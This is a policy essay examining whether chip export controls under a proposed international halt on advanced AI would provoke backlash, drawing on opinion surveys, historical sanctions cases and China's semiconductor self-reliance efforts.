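Unlike a tariff war, a chip embargo does not threaten jobs across a whole economy. Most people in a state outside the halt would never notice that its laboratories had fewer processors, so they would have little reason to tire of the dispute, and their government would probably have less hardship to blame on foreigners. General sanctions would increase both public anger at foreigners and weariness with the dispute, and it is hard to know which would be stronger over the years a halt would have to last. None of these experiments covered air strikes, which could provoke a much larger reaction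 than any trade measure.

*Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), the most recent survey on chip controls, reports the answers of 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Asked for the best response to continued US chip restrictions, 40 percent chose limits on exports of rare earths (metals whose supply China dominates), 35 percent chose more investment in China's own chip industry, 21 percent chose getting round the restrictions through third countries and 4 percent chose direct negotiations. In a trade war, 62 percent wanted their government to retaliate even if that harmed China's economy. Because the survey was a poll and not an experiment, it cannot show what the controls caused.

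These figures weaken a coalition's hope that public discontent will push Beijing to join. They also support the backlash claim less than they appear to, because the most popular answer was to hurt the United States, not to build chips faster. The anger doesn't rule out a deal either. In the same poll, 57 percent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs, but only 5 percent thought China would make great concessions.

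### From public opinion to the AI budget

Ministers and a few companies decide how much compute goes into an AI program, and much of what they decide is secret. Public anger can therefore speed up the program only if it affects their choices.

Steinberg and Tan give some reasons to think that the Chinese government listens to the public. In 2018 it asked for public comments on how to respond to Trump's tariff threats, then justified its own tariffs by saying that public opinion was on its side. But tariffs are a visible policy that affects many businesses. A ministry seems unlikely to ask for comments on the size of a training run, and citizens can't demand that an AI program go faster if they don't know it exists.

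Public opinion may have more influence over whether the state joins the halt. In Yue's experiment, backing down reduced support for the government because it damaged China's reputation for resolve, and signing a treaty under threat of sanctions would look much like backing down. Agarwal, in *US protectionism hits China hardest*, reports a similar warning from a study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics that trade concessions made despite strong domestic opposition could risk a destabilizing backlash. China's government could try to use its control over the media to present the treaty as a victory, but Yue found considerable differences between official messages and what people wrote on social media, so this might not work.

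If this is right, a rally would make a state outside the halt more likely to stay out, but would not necessarily speed up its AI program. A government can refuse to sign and still invest very little in superintelligence. The longer it stays out, however, the longer it remains free to invest more.

Public anger could influence the AI program more directly in a democracy, where legislators vote on budgets and parties can campaign against a foreign embargo. Most of the evidence about AI concerns China, so it is little help in estimating how strong that influence would be.

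### The officials and firms that gain from pressure

A rally could also happen within government and industry, without any need for public involvement. Pressure would strengthen the officials and companies that benefit from self-reliance and weaken those that benefit from trade. The political scientist Etel Solingen has similarly linked the pursuit of nuclear weapons to inward-looking regimes.

*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this could have happened in China. Some Chinese agencies cared more about access to foreign technology, while others cared more about the risk of depending on it. Tan and colleagues argue that unexpected events, which they call knowledge shocks, made the risk impossible to overlook and gave leaders something to unite the agencies around. They analyzed about half a million science and technology articles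 published in more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021, along with policy documents and leaders' speeches.

The two events that stood out were Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013 and the US campaign to isolate Chinese technology companies that began in 2018. Before these shocks, China had tried to develop its own technology while staying connected to the world. Afterwards, official discourse shifted towards self-reliance for the sake of security, and the government reorganized its institutions to put more emphasis on resilience and central control.

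This helps with the dispute over whether China would have done the same without US pressure. FDD is right that the goal of self-reliance is older than the chip controls, but if Tan and colleagues are right, US actions changed what the goal meant and how many agencies took it seriously. Chinese newspapers print what officials allow, however, so the articles are better evidence of the official line than of officials' private arguments. As a before-and-after comparison, the analysis also can't rule out other causes of the change.

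The Snowden disclosures were not coercion, yet they had a similar effect, which suggests that the effect came from learning that dependence was dangerous. China learned this years ago, so a halt coalition that cut off its chips would teach Chinese officials little, although a threat of force would be new. The shock could be greater in a country that has never had to worry about losing access to American chips.

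Pressure can also give companies, most obviously Huawei, an interest in keeping it going. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that wants the government to rethink US export controls, argues that the controls made Huawei a more robust competitor. It estimates that US companies would have sold Huawei $33 billion more between 2021 and 2024 without them. Chinese suppliers that won some of those orders would not welcome the return of American rivals.

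Investors may also see an opportunity in foreign pressure. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business surveyed 1,300 retail investors and 800 finance professionals in April 2025. According to Yicai's *China-US Trade Tensions Are Seen as Opportunity for Chinese Tech*, 46 percent expected the tariff dispute to do Chinese technology more good than harm in the long run, and 28 percent expected the reverse. The survey did not cover whether respondents had invested based on these expectations.

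### When pressure divides the elite

Defenders of sanctions reply that the pressure also hurts some people, who may turn against the policy that provoked it. Frye's later article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, reports that information about the sanctions led some groups of Russians to withdraw support from their government. Yue cites anecdotal evidence that confidence in China's party leadership fell as the trade war escalated. Xi Jinping repeatedly promised stability in employment, trade and investment, and tried to reassure private entrepreneurs, probably because not all of them were rallying behind him.

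Their discontent doesn't seem to have changed China's technology policy, which moved further towards self-reliance during the same years. But officials who preferred trade had a weak case, since Washington was offering no deal they could accuse their rivals of blocking. A halt coalition would offer them such a deal if they believed that the pressure would end once China joined.

It isn't obvious who in China would argue for joining a halt. Chip controls give chipmakers there a protected market but force AI developers to train on worse hardware, so their interests differ. A halt could unite them in opposition, because if China joined, developers would have to give up their most advanced work and chipmakers would lose some of their best customers.

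Exporters, banks and other businesses that depend on foreign markets would have to make the case for joining, along with officials who consider superintelligence dangerous in its own right. Denying chips to the country would cost most of those businesses very little. To give them a reason to lobby for the treaty, the coalition would probably have to impose wider sanctions. These would also hurt ordinary people, and the government could more easily present them as an attack on the nation.

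## When sanctioned countries learn to make what they can no longer buy

A government that defies a halt still needs chips, and if the coalition won't sell them, it has to make its own. Economists call this import substitution, which means replacing imports with goods made at home. The home-market argument for backlash depends on import substitution working, and several countries have tried it under sanctions.

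### How a protected industry learns

Sanctions shut out foreign rivals, which leaves the home market to local producers, and the state often adds loans, subsidies and guaranteed orders. The producers' costs fall as they gain experience. But a producer with captive customers may see little reason to improve, and then quality stalls.

Economists often describe the learning with a curve on which each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage:

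c(Q) = c<sub>1</sub> · Q<sup>−b</sup>

Here Q is everything the producer has made so far and c<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first unit. Suppose each doubling of Q cuts costs by 20 percent (b is then about 0.32), and after a year the producer's costs are still three times the import price. To match that price, it has to raise its total output about thirtyfold. This takes 30 years if it makes the same amount every year, or about seven if its annual output grows by half each year. A small country may therefore never match the import price, even if its government is determined to.

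The curve also applies only if the producer can make the product at all. Some products require steps that very few people in the world know how to do, and when there are many such steps, even a small failure rate at each one can ruin most of the output. A leading-edge chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time and any failure ruined the chip, about 37 percent of the chips would work. At 99 percent, fewer than one in 20,000 would.

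Existing skills help a country through the hard steps, and so do second-best imports, such as parts, machine tools or older models from a seller outside the embargo. *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares nuclear, space, defense and computing cases. It finds that denial works only when several countries jointly and tightly control the supply chain, the target cannot easily adapt and no other partner will sell. It cites the attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s as the opposite extreme. Those controls collapsed because encryption is mathematics, so any competent programmer could write it.

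### Rhodesian factories

Rhodesia is the classic example of a country that succeeded in replacing imports under sanctions. Manufacturing output fell by 6.5 percent in 1966, the first full year of sanctions, and then boomed. The economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1966 to 1974, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Rhodesian Economy* (Bond, 1993). Local industry made 1,059 different products in 1967 and 3,837 in 1970.

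Much of this was easier than it sounds. Rhodesia had built factories in the 1950s for a larger federation, which broke up in 1963. In 1962 Rhodesian manufacturers were using less than 60 percent of their capacity, so they could add products without many new buildings or much new machinery. The new goods included canned asparagus, fifteen kinds of shampoo and seven kinds of swimming-pool paint, none of which takes rare expertise. The government also blocked capital from leaving the country, so money that might have gone to London went into local factories and houses.

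Import substitution in the strict sense accounted for only 30 percent of manufacturing growth between 1964 and 1978, according to a breakdown that Bond takes from the economist Roger Riddell. Growth in home demand accounted for 61 percent and exports for the rest. Riddell thought the main push to replace imports had come before sanctions.

The blockade was also incomplete. South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique helped Rhodesia trade, and an Austrian company sold it equipment to double its iron and steel capacity in a $63 million deal. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) argued that import substitution succeeded because of these gaps. In their account, sanctions kept out enough foreign goods to protect local firms but let in the machines and materials those firms needed. If they were right, a partly enforced embargo could be worse for a coalition than a strict one or none.

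After the boom, manufacturing production fell by 27 percent between 1974 and 1978. Riddell blames war, poor harvests, oil prices and a shortage of foreign exchange, while Bond, who writes as a Marxist, thinks firms had installed far more capacity than such a small market could use. Either way, the easiest imports to replace were running out by then.

### South African weapons and fuel

South Africa tried to make products that were harder to make. The United Nations called for an arms embargo in 1963 and made it mandatory in 1977. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, reports that domestic arms production rose from 26 million rand in 1961 to 2,056 million in 1989, at constant prices. Over about the same period, imports fell from nearly 100 percent of arms procurement to 42 percent. The achievement was real but much smaller than people claimed at the time. A 1988 study, for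 example, reported that Armscor, the state arms company, imported just 5 percent of what it needed.

South Africa's arms industry benefited a great deal from the fourteen years between the two embargoes. France, Italy and others kept selling it licenses and components, and in 1971 two French companies agreed to let South Africa build the Mirage F-1 fighter. By the time the mandatory embargo began, South African firms were already making a wide range of weapons or learning how to. A coalition that started with weak pressure and tightened it slowly would give a state that refused to join a similar chance to learn from foreign suppliers.

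Progress depended on how hard the product was to make. By the late 1980s South Africa was practically self-sufficient in ammunition and armored vehicles, but its aircraft still relied on foreign technology and parts. The CIA intelligence assessment *South Africa* describes front companies and false end-user certificates, and says the dependence on foreign purchases was greatest in high technology. To build its own combat aircraft, South Africa needed a high-performance jet engine. Another CIA assessment noted that only five countries had ever built one, and that none of them wanted to be caught breaking the embargo.

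Engineers avoided some of this by upgrading old weapons instead of designing new ones. Armscor still had to tool up for short production runs and stockpile up to four years' supply of parts it couldn't get at home. By the early 1980s, rising costs and falling orders had led it to cut staff. The home market was too small to use the spare capacity, so Armscor turned to exports.

South Africa's synthetic fuel program began well before sanctions, though it is often described as a response to them. *Between ‘Artificial Economics’ and the ‘Discipline of the Market’* (Sparks, 2016) traces it to 1936, when a mining company bought rights to a German process for turning coal into liquid fuel. The government set up a state company, Sasol, in 1950. Its first plant opened in 1954 and had severe technical problems for the rest of the decade. The state covered the losses with a fuel levy and tariffs, and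 reserved part of the inland market for Sasol's petrol. Oil stayed cheap through the 1960s, and Sasol shelved its plans to expand.

The oil shock of 1973 revived them. The government ordered a second plant, and when the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off South Africa's main source of crude, it almost immediately ordered a third, an exact copy of the second. Both were running in 1982. The learning took decades, but once engineers had a working design, a frightened government could get another plant in about three years. This makes small pilot projects more worrying for a halt than their output suggests. A state that had learned to make a few hundred good chips might be able to make a great many soon after deciding it needed them.

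Sasol still supplied only about 30 percent of the country's petrol, and its fuel never became cheap. Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* reports that after sanctions ended, the government introduced a subsidy to protect Sasol from imports whenever crude fell below $23 a barrel, a threshold it later lowered to $18. IISD's *South Africans Are Paying for Pollution at the Pump* estimates that Sasol's coal-based fuels still received more than 8 billion rand in government support in 2019.

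### Indian supercomputers and rocket engines

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States denied the sale, according to *Supercomputing in India* by C-DAC, the state center that India set up in response. An early account from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, mentions only "delays" and says India was also motivated by confidence in its own engineers. C-DAC opened in 1988 to build a machine that could do a billion calculations a second. It delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

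PARAM succeeded so quickly because India could learn to build the computer and write its software without learning the hardest step, making the chips. A Cray got its speed from a few very fast custom processors, which India could not make. PARAM linked many ordinary processors, which C-DAC could buy abroad. The early machines used transputers, chips from the British firm Inmos, and a later model added Intel processors.

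The project cost 370 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million. That was cheap for a whole research program, but its commercial success was modest. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad, by the time Cray entered the Indian market seven years after the refusal. The new Crays were much more advanced than the one India had originally wanted.

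Parallel machines like PARAM raised doubts about whether anyone could control access to supercomputers. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of American policy, concluded that exports of certain systems could not be controlled effectively, and the US government relied on the study when it relaxed its export rules in 1996. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the study lacked the evidence to support that conclusion. PARAM doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody seriously tried to deny India the small chips it was built from.

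Rocket engines took much longer to develop. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the knowledge to build them from the Soviet Union. The United States objected that the technology could help India make missiles and imposed sanctions in 1992. The next year Russia backed out of sharing the knowledge but agreed to supply finished engines. India's own cryogenic stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after the sanctions.

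India had capable rocket engineers throughout. Russian engines kept its launcher flying while they developed their own, but may also have made that work less urgent. The delay mattered less than it would have in computing, because a hydrogen engine that worked in 1993 was still useful in 2014.

### Russian chips and Soviet computers

Russia's effort to replace imported processors went well until the embargo covered manufacturing, the difficult step. After Western sanctions in 2014, Moscow pushed state bodies to buy Russian processors, which two local companies, Baikal Electronics and MCST, designed. But TSMC made their more advanced chips in Taiwan, on processes of 28 nanometres or finer, and it stopped supplying both companies when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

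The best established production line in Russia, at the Mikron plant near Moscow, worked at around 90 nanometres, which leading manufacturers had reached by about 2004. To make a 28-nanometre design on such a line, engineers have to redo it as a larger and slower chip. Russian firms had learned to design processors through eight years of guaranteed demand, but they still had nowhere to make them. Russia is also a tiny part of the world chip market, so a modern factory there would have had few customers, and buyers went back to buying foreign chips through third countries.

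The Soviet Union had a larger protected market and far longer to learn. From around 1950 the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the CoCom committee. Soviet engineers had built capable early computers and could count on the state to buy whatever they made. In the late 1960s the government decided to build a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, which had come out in 1964. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM had already launched its successor, System/370, and the Soviet Union remained behind for the rest of its existence.

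CoCom was not the only cause of this. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the quantity they produced, and customers had no rival suppliers, so there was little of the feedback that should improve a protected industry. Copying also meant that work on each machine could start only after the Americans had finished theirs. Still, the case is evidence against the view that a big captive market and plenty of state money are enough.

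### Using less of what is missing

Case studies tend to record whether a country made the missing product. Statistical studies find that countries also adapt by needing less of it, which is often faster.

The best-known recent example is China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose 10-fold to 45-fold. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) measured how much each manufacturing industry depended on rare earths and how hard those materials were to replace. They then compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010.

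Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 percent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. In China, where supplies were plentiful, neither effect was statistically significant. One Korean company patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the price rise as the reason in its application.

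This is stronger evidence for backlash than most of the cases, because the denied industries became more competitive as well as less dependent. Alfaro and colleagues explain the result with a model in which scarcity of a hard-to-replace input raises the value of using less of it. In the model, the denied industries shrink before technology adjusts, but later innovation can more than offset the higher cost. That innovation comes partly from drawing inventors away from other problems, which may hurt other industries.

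Earlier studies support the general idea. RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, cites similar findings on energy, fuel-efficient cars and textiles. The 2007 US export rule discussed earlier is another example, since affected Chinese firms increased both their R&D and their patenting.

But the patent surge disappeared after China lifted its restrictions in 2015, and few new foreign producers had entered the market. China still controls about 90 percent of rare-earth processing. Over fifteen years of warning, other countries had found many ways to use less of the metals but had developed little replacement supply, so they were short again when China imposed new restrictions in 2025. ORF America's *How China’s Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* says that refining and magnet-making are the real bottleneck and that complete independence is unlikely in the near term.

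An AI developer short of chips can economize in the same way, by finding algorithms that need less compute. This work could begin at once and would not need a factory. If the rare-earth pattern holds, a coalition should expect the earliest backlash to come from this work, although the shortage of compute for experiments would hinder it.

### Making leading-edge AI chips

AI chips have a large market, but making them takes an unusually large number of hard steps. In a big state outside the halt, AI companies could give a local chipmaker the large and growing orders it needs to improve with experience. A small state's companies could not, and it would probably end up with Russia's problem. But even a big state would have to replace ASML's lithography machines and foreign high-bandwidth memory, which are much closer in difficulty to jet engines than to shampoo.

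AI chips also keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's best data-center chips doubles every 1.43 years in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that rate, if a country took ten years to match today's best chip, its chip would have less than 1 percent of the performance of the best one on sale by then. AMD and Intel, which face no embargo, have narrowed Nvidia's lead without seriously threatening its dominance.

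Under a halt, however, keeping up with Nvidia's latest chip would matter much less, because an outside state would need only enough compute to reach the dangerous level. Its chips would still be worth having if they arrived twenty years late, as India's rocket engine did. They wouldn't have to be cheap either. Sasol needed public support for decades, and a government that wanted one large training run could tolerate chips that no commercial customer would buy.

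The quickest route for a sanctioned state would be to link large numbers of weaker chips that are still for sale, as India did in the 1980s. To prevent this, a coalition would have to control mediocre chips as well as the best ones, which may explain why MIRI's draft covers chips as old as the 28-nanometre generation. The coalition would also have to block sales of the tools, parts and materials for making chips. Otherwise local chipmakers would have both a protected market and the imports they needed to serve it, as Rhodesian firms did under sanctions.

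It is much less certain how long full substitution would take. PARAM took three years with imported chips, and Sasol's third plant took about as long with a proven design. India needed two decades for its engine, and South Africa still imported 42 percent of its arms after a quarter of a century. For a state that already has a substantial chip industry, such as China, a reasonable guess is a few years for usable but inferior chips and more than a decade for a complete leading-edge supply chain. That guess could easily be too long, because none of the earlier countries had China's money, a market as large as China's, or AI to help its engineers.

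## How China's government and firms responded to chip controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 state science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, so China would have spent part of what it has invested in chips since the controls even if they had never been imposed. The earlier program had ambitious goals, but its results were disappointing for most of the time it ran.

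### The program before the controls

In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) to invest in chip companies. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the aim was for China to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan launched in 2015, came with a technical roadmap that set targets for individual kinds of machine. Gregory Allen writes in a study of chipmaking equipment for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that under the roadmap Chinese suppliers were to provide 30 percent of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre processes by 2025, and China was to make its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines before 2030.

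The roadmap came more than two years before the ZTE ban, which began the present series of controls, although the United States had long kept its most advanced chipmaking equipment from China.

Funding alone did not win customers, because Chinese electronics firms preferred foreign chips, which were usually better, and Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools for the same reason. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only a small share of the home market despite years of subsidies. A separate CSIS study, on replacing foreign suppliers, attributes this to customers' reluctance to buy from them. Chinese-made chips met about 30 percent of the country's demand in 2025, less than half the target.

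### What changed in 2018

The ZTE ban of April 2018 showed Chinese leaders that Washington could cripple a large company by cutting off its chip supply. A month later, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that however advanced China's mobile payments were, the country could not compete properly without its own chips and operating systems. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, chip self-sufficiency went from an industrial policy priority to a national security priority. In 2019, Beijing launched a second Big Fund with 204 billion yuan, nearly 50% more than the first.

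Some companies began preparing for controls before any affected them. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced memory-chip makers, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. Allen points out that no significant US controls applied to YMTC then, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

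Threatening controls is awkward for a halt coalition because a threat can immediately spur a state to work toward self-sufficiency, but only cutting off supplies delays its program. YMTC formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers while it could still buy whatever it needed from American ones, much as South African arms makers learned from foreign suppliers before the mandatory embargo.

Huawei also had time to adapt after the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. It kept buying chips that American companies made abroad, stockpiled others, and replaced some with its own designs, which TSMC manufactured. The Commerce Department blocked most of these routes with rules issued in May and August 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent in 2021.

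Huawei's annual reports show that R&D spending as a share of revenue can be a misleading measure. Huawei spent 102 billion yuan on R&D in 2018, 142 billion in 2020, and 143 billion in 2021. R&D rose from 16 to 22 percent of revenue between 2020 and 2021 because revenue collapsed. Still, keeping the research budget steady while selling off other businesses took considerable effort. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan 2026) reports that by 2026 the company was spending more than $27 billion a year on R&D.

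Huawei and YMTC were not typical. Hayakawa and Yang found no increase in R&D among listed firms, and Albertson and colleagues found that such firms shrank sharply. A company with large reserves and a government determined to save it can respond to a cutoff by investing more, but many others probably had less money to invest.

### State money since 2022

China registered a third Big Fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It was 69 percent larger than the second fund, a bigger increase than the second fund's over the first in both yuan and percentage terms. The October 2022 rules may explain some of that increase, but the funds have come about five years apart, so a third was likely around 2024 whatever Washington did.

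Estimates of total support vary widely. CSIS put it at more than $100 billion in 2023, and its localization study gives $150 billion so far. The Cipher Brief cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, for a total of well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, which would include money China has yet to spend. Allen refers to hundreds of billions, counting tax credits and other subsidies. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can say precisely how much annual spending rose after 2022.

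The number of state investments has continued to grow. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The same month, a group of chip companies formed a 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) fund to invest in advanced technology (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). In July the insurer China Life planned a $737 million chip fund. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) links this fund and several others to Beijing's calls for patient investment.

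State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Chen (2026) reports these figures in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* and adds that Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth have been retreating. The state's share could therefore have grown even if the state invested no more than before.

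Private entrepreneurs have followed the same priorities. Morgan Stanley examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 entrants worked on a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in or close to the chip supply chain. Regulators influence which companies can list, so the increase partly reflects official preferences.

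CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* says China's government used to concentrate its spending on chip factories, assuming they could keep buying Western technology. Once that assumption failed, it began to put far more into research on chip design and production. This shift could happen without changing the total budget, but over a decade it could matter more than another few billion dollars for factories.

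### Rules that steer buyers to Chinese chips

The government also creates demand for domestic chips, which costs it less than building factories. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Some data centers that use Chinese AI processors reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity. Charles Sun of Yale describes the last two measures in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan. In May 2026 a Chinese security agency cleared nine types of domestic AI chip, including some from Huawei and Alibaba, for wider use in sensitive sectors.

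Companies have responded quickly. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 units, according to CSIS. Zhipu, a leading AI developer, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company, before the government finished the five-year plan. Sun says it did so because large public contracts now effectively require compatibility with domestic hardware.

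The strongest argument for the backlash claim in CSIS's localization study concerns demand for Chinese chips. Subsidies had paid for the supply, but Chinese companies had mostly resisted decades of official pressure to buy the chips. US policy helped create demand, because a company that feared losing its foreign supplier without warning had its own reason to accept a worse domestic one. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* similarly argues that the controls brought together Chinese organizations that had cared less about self-reliance.

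The latest US restrictions are leading to more of these decisions. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also tightened controls on chip factories and packaging services. After the rule, Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and Enflame said it was developing chips with a domestic supply chain. Both companies design AI chips and rely on others to make them. Their statements are also meant to reassure investors. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren's shares had just fallen to their lowest level since it listed.

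### Huawei's network and the lithography project

In March 2023 the government reportedly put four companies at the center of a new push for chip self-reliance: Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura. CSIS calls Huawei the group's effective leader, with a privileged position to influence chip policy. In 2018, by contrast, Huawei bought its advanced chips from TSMC and had no factories of its own to make them.

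That August, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support, had acquired at least two chip plants and was building three more, partly under other companies' names. The association had a reason to raise the alarm, since its members compete with Huawei and sell to its rivals. But Allen also describes a secret network of manufacturers around Huawei, and subsidiaries that make chipmaking equipment and publish no financial accounts. If he is right, public R&D figures leave out some of China's most determined work.

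China's boldest project is an attempt to build its own version of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. According to CSIS, scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have assembled a prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It also reported that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country, and that the government wanted working chips by 2028.

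China's project to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine looks very much like a crash program, since it is secret, state-directed and urgent. The controls clearly contributed to it. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government cancelled a license to sell SMIC an EUV machine. ASML was ready to deliver it, and SMIC was planning to learn the process with European research labs. If SMIC had received the machine, it would have had much less need of a copy. But China's 2015 roadmap already included the aim of making one domestically by 2030, and a government with that aim might well have bought ASML's machines and taken one apart. The refusal probably changed the project's urgency and secrecy more than its goal.

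Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gives the United States much more credit. In an interview that The New York Times published in November 2026, he asked the reporters to thank Donald Trump, whose first administration imposed the Huawei sanctions. According to Stan, Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the Trump Corridor.

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) cites Huawei executives' acknowledgments that the controls strengthened the company to argue against those controls. But Huawei would benefit if Americans decided the controls were useless and lifted them, and at home it benefits from looking like the company that defied Washington. Executives who believed the controls were helping Huawei would also have little reason to tell American voters. Castro himself works for ITIF, whose funders include corporations. Huawei's account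 can't settle whether the company would be stronger or weaker today without the sanctions, under which it lost most of its smartphone business and had to sell its Honor brand.

### Did the controls cause the acceleration?

The two CSIS studies disagree about how much of this effort the controls caused. The localization study, from early 2026, says the controls accelerated the adoption of Chinese equipment. Allen, writing in late 2024, accepts that the controls made China's government and companies want their own technology more, but argues that this doesn't prove they got it sooner, because success depends on more than desire. He also notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls.

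Allen's best evidence on effort is the R&D spending of the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chip equipment. It grew extremely fast from 2015 and slightly more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the measures of 2018 to 2020 increased China's interest without making foreign help much harder to get. In his account, that interest was close to its maximum by 2022, so the new rules mainly made progress more difficult. He admits that other explanations fit too, and his figures leave out Huawei's subsidiaries, where any surge might have been largest.

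In the contest model's terms, the first American measures raised the stakes and the later ones raised the cost of competing, which is the worst order for slowing a rival. Allen warns that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy, including more Chinese investment, with few of its benefits.

Allen's comparison between industries is less convincing. He cites a Bernstein Research review, which found that China was likely to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. China progressed more slowly in harder technologies, and it did not advance or invest most in the areas with the strictest controls. But Washington deliberately restricted the technologies that were hardest to replace, so China could have made a huge extra effort in those areas and still progressed more slowly than in easier ones.

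The market-share figures are puzzling for the localization study because Chinese toolmakers' rise to 35 percent of the equipment market came late. In 2023, a year after the October 2022 rules, their share was 9.6 percent according to Allen's data and 15 percent according to Bernstein's estimate. That was roughly the same as before the controls, so any benefit to Chinese toolmakers hardly showed in their market share at first.

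Chinese chipmakers first turned to other foreign toolmakers and bought more from Chinese ones later. One likely reason for the delay is that they were buying foreign tools while they still could. The heads of two Dutch equipment firms, ASML and ASM, said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study of monthly trade data, finds that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after the US measures.

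By 2025 Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share mostly in equipment for older kinds of chips. Foreign firms could still sell much of this equipment to China, so buyers did not have to switch. They may have feared the next round of controls, as YMTC had in 2019, or simply found that the Chinese tools were now good enough. The first explanation supports the localization study and the second supports Allen, but market share alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

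American pressure from 2018 onwards probably made China's existing chip program more urgent and brought it reluctant customers, while the rules of October 2022 added less than their critics suggest. If Chinese interest was already near its maximum by then, a halt coalition that denied China chips might not expand the program much. Allen goes further, saying that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop replacing American equipment. That weakens the case for lifting the controls, but also means part of the backlash from 2018 may be permanent.

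### A chip program or an AI program

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, covers the years to 2030 and is the first since the release of ChatGPT and the October 2022 chip controls. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in certain key technologies. The Communist Party proposal behind the plan, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, lists integrated circuits first, followed by industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but doesn't include AI in that list.

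On chips, the plan calls for better advanced manufacturing, key equipment and materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory, according to an English translation published by WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. The same table of new industries also covers hydrogen, batteries and large aircraft. The plan aims for total Chinese R&D spending, public and private, to grow by more than 7 percent a year, compared with growth of 9.1 percent in 2025. Neither the range of industries nor the spending target suggests that China is preparing to set aside its other priorities to focus on chips.

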